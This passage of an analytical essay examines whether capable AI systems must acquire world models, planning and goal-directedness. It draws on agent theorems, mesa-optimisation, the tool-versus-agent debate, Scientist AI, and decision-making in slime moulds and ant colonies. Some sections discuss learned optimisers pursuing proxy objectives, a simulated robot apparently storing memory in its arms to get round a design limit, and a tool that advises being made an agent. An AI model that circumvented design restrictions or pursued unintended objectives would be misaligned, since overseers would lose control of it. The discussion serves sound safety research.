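Even a poor agent must have the information if it can pursue long enough goals. An agent with δ = 0.9 might succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, yet at depth 1,001 the error is at most about 0.065. But the bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001 and δ is 0.1, the error at depth 101 can reach 0.005, which is five times P. An imperfect agent can therefore know very little about rare dangers.

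Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices alone. With goals up to a depth setting of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least trained agents to 0.034 for the most trained. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Because the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, the experiment supports the extraction method but not the claim that agents built without a model must acquire one, which rests on the proof alone.

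### Why short-sighted agents are exempt

At n = 1 the denominator of the bound is zero, so the formula places no limit on the error. Richens and colleagues showed that no method can recover any information about the size of any transition probability from an agent that is perfect only at goals concerning the very next step.

Suppose a robot wants a lamp to be on at the next step and can press a red or a green button. It presses red. Red may work 90 per cent of the time and green 20 per cent, or red 11 per cent and green 10 per cent. Red would still be a best choice if both buttons were equally likely to work. The robot's choice is therefore consistent with any probability that red works. For immediate goals, an agent only has to rank its actions, while the ten-push bets also depend on how likely the outcome is.

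Brooks could still be right about many systems, because a system can respond perfectly to each situation as it arises without containing a world model in Richens's sense. He would be wrong only about systems that can also take on long, varied goals.

### Random choices and hidden states

The agents in Richens's theorem never act at random and always see the true state of their environment. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions. For agents that act at random, δ must be below 0.5, because a robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would succeed at least half as often as the best robot while knowing nothing about the door.

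Cifuentes also simplified the goals. An "at most 6 in ten" bet covers hundreds of sequences of successes and failures, but each new bet involves only two. The agent chooses, for example, between three openings in a row and a single failure to open. For the stiff door, three openings in a row have a chance of 0.7³ = 0.343, which is higher than the 0.3 chance of a single failure, while four have a chance of 0.7⁴ = 0.240, which is lower. An agent that prefers three openings to one failure, and one failure to four openings, has placed the probability of opening between about 0.68 and 0.72, and bets on longer runs narrow that range.

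The result about hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. It holds because the goals still refer to the true states. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make the required number of attempts, though it won't notice when it does, and it loses nothing by wandering because there is no deadline. The only informed choice is the first move, which has to reflect the true probability. If the goals referred to what the agent can observe, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for delay might make the theorem false. This part of the extension therefore depends on a rather artificial kind of goal.

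In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) handled hidden states more naturally, using tests in which the agent bets on whether it will make certain observations after a given series of actions. Nayebi also replaced the requirement of competence at every goal with a limit on average regret, where regret is the proportion of the best achievable success rate that the agent misses.

Suppose the right bet on a test wins 75 per cent of the time and the wrong bet wins 25 per cent. An agent that always makes the wrong bet has a regret of two thirds on that test, because its win rate is two thirds below the best possible. If an agent's regret averages 0.02 over all tests, and half the tests are at least this clear, then on those clear tests it can choose the wrong bet with an average probability of at most 6 per cent. To bet that well, it must have some way of telling which outcome is more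 likely.

These simple bets show only which side of 50 per cent a probability lies on, because an agent bets the same way at 60 per cent as at 90. Nayebi instead has the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with known odds, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern used gambles to measure utility. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and an agent that always chooses optimally, the typical error is at most 0.05.

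A related theorem concerns memory. Suppose two hotel corridors look identical, and only the lift a guest took reveals whether turning left leads to the right room. An agent whose memory is the same after either lift has to bet the same way in both corridors. If the correct bets are opposite and each would win 75 per cent of the time, its average regret across the two is at least one third. An agent with low regret on such tests must therefore remember which lift it took.

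The same reasoning applies when conditions switch between regimes, such as plenty and scarcity, that call for opposite bets. The agent must then track the current regime whenever it matters. Nayebi compares such persistent internal variables to moods and emotions, but only in function. The comparison seems loose, because an agent with two regimes to track could meet the requirement with a single on-off switch.

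Nayebi's work also contains the most direct result about convergence. If two agents face the same family of tests, their regret approaches zero, and both are minimal, then their memories must sort histories into exactly the same groups. An agent is minimal if its memory separates two histories only if the tests call for different confident bets. The two agents may label the groups differently, but each label in one memory corresponds to exactly one label in the other.

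The result depends mainly on minimality, which the theorem assumes and does not derive. An agent that also remembers something it doesn't need, such as the colour of the carpet, falls outside the result, however well it performs. Two agents that face different tests may share very little. Nayebi says that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test. But he suggests that shared demands could help explain the similarities researchers have measured between separately trained networks.

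### Competence in patches

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, question whether any realistic agent meets Richens's assumption. They prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the current state and the goal will do worse than that rate allows on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. Small shortfalls could add up, since an agent that is 95 per cent as successful as possible at one task will be less than 1 per cent as successful as possible at completing a hundred such tasks in a row.

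This weakens one of the more striking consequences of the original theorem, that for any δ below 1, the estimate becomes as accurate as one likes if the goals are deep enough. Richens and colleagues' mathematics is right, but no imperfect agent of the kind Lu and colleagues studied can keep the same δ as the goals deepen. The bound still applies at any depth the agent can manage.

Lu and colleagues therefore assess one transition at a time. They construct goals whose best possible success rate depends on a single probability and check whether the agent's choices on those goals are consistent with a low failure rate. If they are, the agent's estimate of that probability is accurate. For small δ, the bound on the estimate's error is tighter than Richens's. In one comparison at a depth of 100, the new bound was 0.0067, while Richens's formula gave 0.0531.

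They illustrated this with an agent that had explored only part of a 625-cell maze. They placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the check, and a pen and paper at ones that had failed it. The agent reliably took near-optimal routes to the key and then the door. When it had to fetch the pen and write on the paper, it moved erratically and often got stuck in loops.

To run the check, the tester has to know the true probability or have a good estimate of it, perhaps from a simulator. Behaviour alone isn't enough. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly, one can always construct an imaginary world in which the same behaviour would count as competent. So an observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether the agent failed because it had a false picture of the real world or because it planned badly with a true one.

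### What competent agents have to share

These theorems support a kind of convergence. If two agents of any design satisfy Richens's conditions with δ = 0.1 and depth 101, each one's implied estimate for the stiff door is within 0.07 of the truth, so the two estimates are within 0.14 of each other. A burglar and a locksmith want different things, but if both are good at opening a certain lock, both must have information about how it responds.

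Competent agents' aims need not converge. In Richens's theorem, the agent pursues whatever goal someone else gives it. The theorem therefore assumes flexible goal-directedness and can't explain why an intelligent system would have it. An agent with δ = 0 chooses exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would if it valued success at 1 and failure at 0. But those utilities change with every new goal, and the proof doesn't combine them into a lasting utility function of the agent's own.

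For the same reason, the theorem does not apply directly to a base language model, which continues text and need not pursue the goals described in that text. The model may still acquire much of the same information. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, notes that the model's training text is full of descriptions of actions and their consequences, so learning to predict the text could also teach the model how the world responds to actions. This is plausible, but the proofs don't establish it.

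The information that competent agents must share is also narrower than human understanding. Nayebi shows that it covers what would happen if the agent took an action but not, in general, what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The same patients may recover either way, or the drug may cure exactly those who would have stayed ill and keep the rest from recovering. An agent could perfectly predict the recovery rates with and without the drug and have no information about which is true.

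The theorems also don't establish that an agent uses the information as a model. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that their proof shows a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, but doesn't show that the agent plans with it. Their test environment has 20 states and five actions, which makes 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With fifty tries for each, the proof needs about 100,000 bets. A program could store the correct first move for every bet in a table and then move at random, which Cifuentes showed is good enough when there is no deadline. An observer could recover an accurate world model from this program, even though the program never predicts or plans anything.

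Whether this refutes Brooks depends on what counts as a model. Zhu calls the term surprisingly ambiguous and notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. Richens and colleagues have shown that long-range competence requires a model in that broad sense. But Brooks was objecting to explicit descriptions that a system stores and consults, and the table-driven program has no such description of its environment. Tables quickly become impractical, though, because the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. An agent that handles a large share of those goals has to work out its answers instead of looking them up. That is a practical reason to expect something closer to planning, but it isn't part of the proof.

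## Whether training, competition or self-modification turns simple systems into planners

The theorems about world models don't explain how a system without goals would acquire them. Some people think planning will arise in systems whose makers never asked for it. Others expect people to build planners on purpose because planners are useful. People debating the question often merge these claims. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes both within a few lines, saying that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective, and that companies are trying to make them agentic because customers want that.

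In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) calls it "not at all obvious" that a sufficiently capable AI must be an agent, but he expects that people will choose to build agents anyway. Krueger's thesis is about planning that arises without anyone intending it, so only cases in which nobody was trying to build an agent can support it.

### Planning as the simplest solution

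In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) give the most detailed argument that planning will arise without anyone designing it in. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching.

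Training is a search through possible settings of a network's internal numbers. Hubinger and colleagues ask when that search will produce a network that itself searches, which they call a mesa-optimiser and many people now call an "inner optimiser". Noughts and crosses doesn't need one, since a few rules give perfect play. Chess may need one. The best chess programs of the time combined a trained network with a hand-written search procedure, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained to play well without that procedure would plausibly have to learn something like it.

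A toy model shows why. Measure the work of finding a good policy in bits, where each bit cuts the set of candidate policies in half. Suppose training supplies P bits altogether, and the environment contains N situations that each need a different policy. Training can put all its bits into ready-made habits, which it must divide among the N situations. Or it can use f(x) of them to build a search that supplies x bits in whatever situation comes up. Each situation then gets

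(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and a search that provides 10 bits in every situation uses 500 of it. With 10 situations, habits alone provide 100 bits per situation, while the search and the remaining habits together provide 60. With 1,000 situations, habits alone provide 1 bit per situation, while the combination provides 10.5. Including the search is better when there are more than 50 situations.

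Hubinger and colleagues admit that their model makes many questionable assumptions. Critics should worry most about the assumption that the situations have nothing in common. A chess player's habit of protecting the king is useful in millions of positions, so the player may need far fewer policies than there are positions. A large stock of habits, each tied to a type of context, might then be as easy to learn as a search procedure.

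The paper's other argument rests on the tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions to their training data. Suppose a network must output a path through one long, complicated maze. A general path-finding procedure takes much less information to specify than a list of every turn. A training process that strongly favoured short programs might therefore produce a solver for all mazes from just one example.

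But a program can be short and general without searching. Someone who keeps a hand on the left wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outside, without comparing routes. The simplicity argument is good evidence that training favours general procedures over memorised answers, but weaker evidence that those procedures will be planners.

Hubinger and colleagues also expect pressure for fast answers to favour habits over search, because a habit gives its answer at once and a search takes time. They thought habits suited most models of 2019, because developers spent vastly more computation on training a model than on running it. Reasoning models have since changed that balance by working through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that search would be easier for a system to implement if it could store and recall intermediate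 results.

One of its suggestions applies directly to text predictors. People plan, so predicting them may require machinery for planning, and a network with that machinery could use it for other things. If so, imitation alone could produce a planner, though the aims it pursued might still be only those of the characters it was writing.

Even a network that does search might not be much like a rational agent. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but a footnote adds that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Even if inner search made systems choose in similar ways, their objectives could still differ from each other and from what their designers intended. If every door in the training mazes is red, a network that learns to look for red things will do as well in training as one that learns to look for doors.

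### One algorithm or many

The AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis has made a stronger claim, that general intelligence is a single discrete algorithm that a mind either has or lacks. On his view, a system without it could acquire impressive skills and still not be generally intelligent. Gradualists think generality comes in degrees, while people with a modular view think it is how a large enough collection of separate abilities looks from outside.

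Hubinger and colleagues raise a related difficulty, which they call reachability. Training changes a network in small steps, and roughly speaking, each step has to improve the score. Training may therefore fail to find an algorithm that is useless until most of its parts are in place, however well the finished version would perform. If the core of general intelligence is an algorithm of this kind, ordinary training might miss it for a long time and then find it rather suddenly.

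However, some kinds of planning are useful in small amounts. A chess program that looks two moves ahead usually beats one that looks one move ahead, and looking three moves ahead is better still. Training could build up such a search gradually, and an observer would see steady progress with no obvious moment when the program acquired the algorithm. So even if every general intelligence ends up running the same algorithm, the gradualists could be right about how that algorithm develops.

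If general intelligence depended on a single core procedure for solving any problem, every generally intelligent mind would share it, which would considerably reduce the variety of possible minds. The procedure would not by itself make those minds rational agents, because it could go unused until someone supplied a problem. Showing that it comes with lasting preferences takes a further argument.

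### A walker with no memory

Designers can also try to keep a system simple by leaving something out. In one small case, a system apparently got round such a limit while OpenAI was training simulated robots. One humanoid had to run towards a flag whose position kept changing, and get up again when it fell, while the simulation pelted it with cubes. The network that controlled it chose each movement from the current sensor readings alone and carried no internal state from one instant to the next.

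The position of the robot's body did carry over from one moment to the next, though. If the network raises an arm, its next sensor readings will include the raised arm, which can affect what it does then. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they believed the agent sometimes used its arms to store information.

They reported this as a belief and described no test of it, such as holding the arms still to see whether the robot got worse. If they were right, the network could develop a memory without having that as a goal, because training rewarded better running and so preserved arm movements that happened to store useful information. Krueger, who only partly remembered an example of this kind, concluded more generally that a system can extend its abilities by taking resources from its surroundings, without modifying itself. This suggests that restricting an AI's design may not be enough to keep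 it safe. It doesn't show that the AI will become a rational agent, because even if the robot gained a memory, its task remained just as narrow.

### What self-improvement may never reach

A system that can rewrite itself could become rational more directly. Omohundro expected such systems to make themselves more like rational economic agents, but Krueger thought this assumed a system that was already rational enough to want the change. Krueger suspected that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes improve themselves without ever getting past certain limits.

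His analogy comes from the ordinals, which continue past the finite numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on to ω, the first infinite ordinal. Adding one to a finite number always gives another finite number, so repeatedly adding one never reaches ω. Getting to ω + 1 this way requires starting at ω. Likewise, an agent might keep making the sort of improvements it can already appreciate and never arrive at a different kind of reasoning.

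In the discussion under Krueger's post, Donald Hobson gave an example of an agent that cares only about the next hour. At two o'clock it cares about the hour until three, and at half past two about the hour until half past three, so its preferences keep shifting. Hobson argued that if it builds a successor, the successor's preferences will be fixed but still narrow, because it will only ever care about the first hour after its creation. Krueger replied that an agent which considers nothing beyond its current decision would probably not build a successor, except by accident.

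Krueger's proposed limit comes from decision theory. An agent that considers only what its choices cause may see an advantage in being the kind of agent that keeps commitments, and may change itself into one. But if someone has already predicted its behaviour and acted on the prediction, nothing the agent does now can change that, so it has no reason to start keeping commitments to that person. Krueger said it would have to have been the kind that keeps commitments all along.

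These cases make the limits believable but don't show how common they are. The analogy also depends on rationality being a single scale, which Krueger said it isn't. His main argument against convergence was that rationality looks largely like a design choice. Engineers can make an agent short-sighted, or give it a flawed model of its environment, and it may still do its job extremely well. One reply is that rational agents will outcompete the rest, partly because they are harder to exploit. Krueger thought this fairly weak, given how hard it is to process information in a complicated world and how irrational people seem to be.

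He also thought outside selection could take AIs across boundaries that self-improvement would not. If developers make many random variants of a program and keep whichever performs best, they may keep one that reasons in a way its predecessor would never have chosen. Mathematicians get to ω by a similar change of method, taking the limit of the whole sequence of finite numbers instead of adding one again.

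However, selection favours whatever succeeds, which need not be a planner. Krueger imagined a replicator that has no world model or planning procedure but is so well adapted to conditions on Earth that it displaces us. Competition would have produced something formidable, but Krueger's own thesis would not hold for it.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, doubted that anyone could be confident enough to dismiss the thesis. He argued that raising the possibility as a concern should take much less evidence than dismissing it, and that even a 1 per cent chance would have most of the same practical consequences. This is sensible advice about precautions, but it doesn't make the thesis more likely. Demski added that even if a capable system stayed free of goals, someone could still use it to make an agent.

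### Why people build agents anyway

In the early 2010s, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for building AI as a tool rather than an agent. A "tool", in his sense, calculates which action would best serve some purpose and displays the result, while an agent also carries out the action. Most software already works as a tool. A route planner, for example, shows a driver the best route and isn't built to trick the driver into taking it. Karnofsky saw no reason why very intelligent software shouldn't work the same way.

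*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, replies that agents will outcompete tools economically and will also be more intelligent. The economic argument is hard to dispute. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast. People can also become a source of errors. In the first human-computer chess teams, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. By about 2007, according to the essay, teams increasingly won because a human on the opposing team had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

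Customers usually want an outcome. Someone who asks for directions wants to be at the destination, and would gladly skip the driving. Shah made the related argument, in his exchange with Krueger, that because people have goals, a person and an AI working together must be goal-directed as a whole. Nobody yet knew how to achieve that with a superintelligent AI without making the AI itself goal-directed, so he expected people to build goal-directed ones.

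Gwern's more ambitious argument, from intelligence, is that the best agent should never do worse than the best tool, because an agent can always refrain from acting, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help. Acting also helps with learning. A medical trial that can stop early, or move patients towards the more informative treatment, often yields more information from fewer patients than one with a fixed plan. A network that can focus on the ambiguous part of an image recognises more images.

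This is a very broad use of the word "action". Neither a network that attends to one corner of a photograph nor a rule for ending a trial has preferences about how the world turns out. The examples are good evidence that strong predictors will control their own computation, but that is far from being goal-directed. The distinction is less clear when a system chooses experiments in the outside world, because it must then act to learn.

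A tool might also advise its owner to make it an agent. *Tools want to become agents* supposes that someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the tool, which may be the most capable thing its owner has, so the best plan may be to let it act. The title overstates this, because the tool has correctly answered a question and becomes an agent only if its owner takes the advice.

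### Designs that leave the agent out

The engineer Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed that general intelligence could consist of a large collection of services, each performing a bounded task. Some would develop new services, so the collection could expand to do almost anything people wanted. AI could also speed up its own development this way, without any single system that improves itself or pursues a goal across all its work.

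A service can use wide knowledge of the world and still do only one job. Drexler's example is translation, which benefits from such knowledge but ends when the text is in the other language. He allows that individual services may be agents, even rational ones. If they are, the whole collection still need not maximise anything, just as Bales's company board could vote in a cycle although every member had consistent preferences.

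Hubinger and colleagues saw an advantage in this arrangement, because inner search helps less when training tasks are narrow. In their toy model, restricting the task makes N small. Drexler held that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value" over services, but *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the leading AI companies as focused on generalist agents that could plan and act across almost every task people do. Their choice is some evidence about demand, but much weaker evidence about whether a collection of services would work. Drexler conceded in 2019 that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a system of services needed further study. In *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* (2025), he traced common intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every earlier example had evolved biologically.

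In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors propose a different design called Scientist AI. One part generates theories of cause and effect that would explain the available data. The other estimates the probability that a given answer to a question is true by averaging over those theories, giving more weight to the better-supported ones. Unlike a language model, Scientist AI is meant to distinguish whether a claim is true from whether someone wrote it.

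Scientist AI is a proposed design based on the argument that dangerous agency needs intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goals. It keeps the intelligence but can act only by reporting probabilities. Since each well-posed question has just one correct probability, a perfectly trained system would have no choice about what to report. It learns from a fixed set of data and keeps no memory from one question to the next. In effect, the design tries to keep the system like Krueger's cat-and-dog classifier, which improves its guesses without changing the test.

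The system could still acquire goals if designers rewarded it for long-run accuracy, because it could score better by making the world more predictable. Predictions can also cause what they predict. If a trusted system announces that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and make it fail, whereas they might have stayed if the system had announced that the bank was safe. Either forecast would then have come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give. Bengio and his co-authors would therefore ask the system for the probability of an event on the assumption that nobody sees its answer.

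Scientist AI is largely a research plan. A real network would only approximate the correct probabilities, and researchers have so far tried the methods for generating theories on small, specialised problems. Hubinger's argument applies here too, since a network that answers hard questions may well learn to search through possible explanations. But a search for the most likely explanation doesn't aim at any particular outcome in the world, so Scientist AI could perform one and still lack goals about the world.

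As with a base model, a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what someone with a certain goal would do next and having another program carry out the answers. Bengio and his co-authors propose using a second copy of the system to screen questions and answers for likely harm. They add that technical measures alone can't deal with the risk, and call for laws and international treaties.

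## Animals, insect colonies and slime moulds as test cases

Drexler's AI services and Scientist AI are mostly proposals, so they can't yet show whether a capable system without goals would stay that way. Evolution has been producing intelligent systems for hundreds of millions of years, without a designer steering them towards agency. If capable systems tend to become alike or rational, living things should show some trace of it.

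### Similar abilities in different bodies

In convergent evolution, organisms with different origins develop similar features. Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar's *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (2023) gives the example of sharks and dolphins, which have very similar bodies although their early ancestors looked quite different. Both hunt fish at speed, and the physics of water favours that shape. A feature can be common without being convergent. Many animals have hooves, but they inherited them from one ancestor, so their hooves count as a single case.

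Intelligence seems to have evolved more than once. Kulveit and Hadshar list primates, elephants, whales and dolphins, and corvids (the crow family), and say there may be many other cases, depending on the threshold. Gilestro describes New Caledonian crows that make hooked tools, bend wire into hooks and use one tool to fetch another. Octopuses open jars and find their way through mazes. Crow and octopus brains differ greatly from ours. The mammalian cortex has layers, while much of the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists of clusters of neurons, and an octopus has most of its neurons in its arms.

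Some of these abilities don't require a large brain. A bee has about a million neurons. In a 2017 experiment by Olli Loukola and colleagues, which Gilestro recounts, bumblebees watched a trained bee roll a ball to a target to earn sugar water. When the observers were later left alone with the apparatus, they rolled the closest ball, although the trained bee had moved one further away. Simple copying would have led them to the distant ball, so they had apparently learned that a ball must end up on the target and found an easier way to get one there. This is a modest form of goal-directedness, and it doesn't show whether a bee's preferences are consistent.

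The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei and no neurons, and it can spread over 900 square centimetres. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) reviews its abilities. In the best-known experiment, Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues filled a maze with slime mould and placed food at two points. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and the longer routes until one tube remained, along the shortest path. In a later study, Nakagaki's laboratory laid out food in the pattern of the stations around Tokyo, and in about 26 hours the slime mould built a network roughly as efficient as the real railway.

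No part of the cell needs a map to do this. Each part pulses, faster near food and slower near light, and pulls its neighbours towards its own rhythm. The pulsing pushes fluid through the tubes. Tubes on short routes carry more fluid and thicken, which lets them carry still more, while the others shrink. The organism also leaves a trail of slime and usually avoids it, so the trail works as a memory outside the body, much as the arms of OpenAI's simulated robot may have done. Some of its feats are less impressive than they look. Reid points out that the walls of one maze confined the scent of the food to the corridors, so the slime mould only had to follow it.

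### One kind of intelligence or countless kinds

Similar abilities in such different bodies could mean that there is only one way to be intelligent. *The Singular Intelligence Hypothesis*, an essay by a computer scientist, proposes that any system with enough computational power will inevitably develop the traits we associate with intelligence, whatever its origin or structure. It argues that if Sloman's space of possible minds were large and varied, separate lineages would rarely produce similar minds. Yet people can often understand and even predict the behaviour of crows and octopuses, and ChatGPT doesn't seem exotic either.

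The essay's author calls this only the roughest sketch, and concedes that ChatGPT learned from text that people wrote and from people's reactions to its answers. A network trained to match human writing would seem familiar however many kinds of intelligence were possible, so machines give the argument little support and it depends mostly on the animals.

Stephen Wolfram, in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, also treats minds as computations but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. According to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost any system whose behaviour isn't obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other's. The swirling patterns in a planet's atmosphere are then as computationally sophisticated as a human brain, and Wolfram concludes that the weather has a mind, though not a human-like one. He infers that intelligence is all around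 us, and that we fail to recognise it because most of it is too unlike ours for us to communicate with.

If Wolfram is right about computation, the singular hypothesis can't be right as it stands, because a storm has abundant computational power but never develops tool use or problem-solving. Something else must be needed, such as natural selection or training. But Wolfram's storms don't show that highly capable minds can be alien, because he uses "intelligence" so broadly that it doesn't require achieving anything. He says himself that there is no obvious way to attribute purposes to the weather. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a storm given no goal has no intelligence score.

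One weakness of the argument from animals is common ancestry. Crows, octopuses, bees and people all descend from animals that already had neurons, so evolution was adapting the same basic parts each time. Kulveit and Hadshar argue that every case of convergence depends on a shared starting point. Sharks and dolphins have similar body shapes, but both have backbones, and invertebrates that live in the same conditions don't develop that shape. Animal minds may likewise converge only among creatures that have nerve cells, and bodies to feed and protect. A language model has neither. The slime mould broadens the sample because it lacks neurons, but even its pulsing relies on the same contractile machinery as human muscle.

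Animals also share a physical world. Reid observes that organisms with and without brains face much the same challenges, because both must deal with food, danger and obstacles. That alone could produce similar skills in very different minds, just as Nayebi's theorems imply that two agents which do well on the same tests must keep track of some of the same things. Other minds may be an important part of that world. Kulveit and Hadshar discuss the hypothesis that intelligence grows when animals compete to understand each other, since a mind is much harder to model than a fruit tree. The animals they list are all social, but octopuses are mostly solitary, so this can't be the only route to intelligence.

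People also decide which animals count as intelligent. Gilestro, who studies insect cognition, says we recognise the octopus partly because it opens jars and solves mazes, as people do. Fish do badly by such standards, although their memory for three-dimensional space and their sensitivity to electromagnetic fields may be real cognitive abilities that our tests miss. We count animals as intelligent when they do things we understand, so the fact that we find their intelligence understandable is almost no evidence about how varied intelligence is. Researchers have also wrongly dismissed animal abilities as instinct or mimicry, so we probably overlook some minds that do resemble ours.

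### Preferences that change with the options on offer

Biologists test whether animals have become rational agents by checking whether their choices are consistent, since similar abilities don't show this. The tests often add a decoy, which is an inferior option. Suppose a shop sells a plain kettle for £40 and a better one for £90. If it adds a £95 kettle that is worse than the £90 one, more customers may buy the £90 kettle. Economists call this a violation of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. A shopper who gave each kettle a fixed value and bought the most valuable one wouldn't switch.

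Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman tested slime moulds, which have no neurons, to find out whether such violations come from the way neurons work. In the experiment described in National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, slime moulds were equally likely to choose food with 3 per cent oatmeal in the dark and food with 5 per cent oatmeal under bright light, which damages them. The researchers then added food with 1 per cent oatmeal in the dark. This was worse than the 3 per cent food, which was just as dark, but it had the advantage of darkness over the 5 per cent food. The slime moulds mostly ignored the new food, yet about 80 per cent of them now chose the 3 per cent food and about 20 per cent chose the 5 per cent food. The shift appeared in slime moulds that had gone hungry, according to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*.

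*Brainless but Multi-Headed* (Beekman and Latty, 2015) concludes from similar shifts in humans, birds and bees that organisms generally compare options with each other rather than giving each an absolute value. That goes a little too far, because the evidence from bees is mixed. *No evidence of a decoy effect in bees* (Armand, 2026) reports no decoy effect from flowers without nectar, and notes that in an earlier experiment with two kinds of decoy, only one had an effect.

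Some animals have cyclic preferences, like the academic whom the dean could exploit. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that, at certain concentrations, nematode worms preferred the smell of trimethylthiazole to that of isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but preferred diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. A group of worms could show this cycle even if each worm's preferences were consistent, as happened with the votes of Bales's company board. The researchers ruled that out and traced the cycle to the way one smell alters a single sensory neuron's response to another.

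*Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows mathematically that an animal can violate both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives while getting food at the highest possible rate, because the options in front of it can carry information about what it will find next. Such violations are therefore not necessarily evidence that natural selection tolerates a lot of irrationality.

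Suppose a bird can eat either a berry, which provides 2 units of energy and takes one minute to eat, or a nut, which provides 5 units and takes four minutes. If there is no other food in the area, it should eat the nut. But if it also sees a poor-quality seed of a kind that grows only in rich areas, where it can collect 1.5 units a minute after finishing the berry, it should choose the berry, even though it never eats the seed. After four minutes it will have 2 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5 units, compared with 5 from the nut.

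Nobody has shown that this explains the slime mould's shift. But the example does show that an organism whose choices between foods look inconsistent may be consistently pursuing something else, which is Shah's difficulty about utility functions. The difficulty is more manageable in biology because we can at least use evolutionary theory to predict what an organism should pursue. An animal's behaviour should tend to increase its number of surviving descendants, and consistency in a laboratory matters only so far as it helps with that.

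### Colonies that are more consistent than their ants

An ant colony makes decisions as a group, so researchers can compare how consistently the colony and its individual ants choose. *Temnothorax rugatulus* is a small ant that lives in rock crevices and moves to a new nest when its old one breaks. In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave isolated ants and whole colonies the same difficult choice between two nest sites, sometimes with an unattractive third site as a decoy. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two good sites depending on the decoy they had experienced, while the colonies kept the same preference with or without the decoy.

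The likely reason is that hardly any ant in a colony compares nests, so a decoy has few comparisons to distort. Each scout usually knows one site and recruits other ants to it, more effectively if the site is good. The recruits do the same, so the better site gains ants faster. This division of labour also helps when there are many options. Lone ants usually pick the better nest when choosing between one good and one poor site, but with four of each their choices are closer to chance. Colonies do equally well in both cases.

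Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, checked this explanation by timing the decisions. Weighing two nests against each other should take longer than judging one, but if the nests are in a race, with the ants moving into whichever gathers enough support first, having two should speed up the decision. Suppose a good nest on its own takes 60 or 100 minutes to win acceptance, with equal probability, and a poor one takes 80 or 140, so the averages are 80 and 110 minutes. When both are available and the faster one wins, the average falls to 75. The poor nest wins a quarter of the time, and only when it takes 80 minutes rather than 140.

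Lone ants took longer when they had two nests to choose from, and colonies took less time, as the race predicts. But the colonies were not more accurate. They chose the poor nest in about 18 per cent of trials, compared with about 16 per cent for lone ants. Sasaki, Granovskiy and colleagues (2013) found in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* that the colonies' advantage disappears when the options are easy to tell apart. Yong (2013) reported in *Madness of Crowds* that single ants do better in such cases.

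The comparison is also slightly unfair to individual ants. Sasaki and colleagues note that a worker rarely decides anything alone and did not evolve to do so. The experiments therefore compare a colony doing its normal work with an ant in a situation it would rarely face.

Even so, the result matters for convergence because these ants are inconsistent alone but consistent together, the reverse of Bales's company board. Consistency seems to depend much more on how the parts are connected than on how clever they are. Spreading a decision over many parts doesn't guarantee consistency, since the slime mould also combines the reactions of many small regions, and a decoy changes its choices. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* traces this to the way early support for an option attracts more support. The best strength for that feedback depends on the number of options, so a group that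 uses it will sometimes look irrational when an experimenter adds another.

### One puzzle for ants and people

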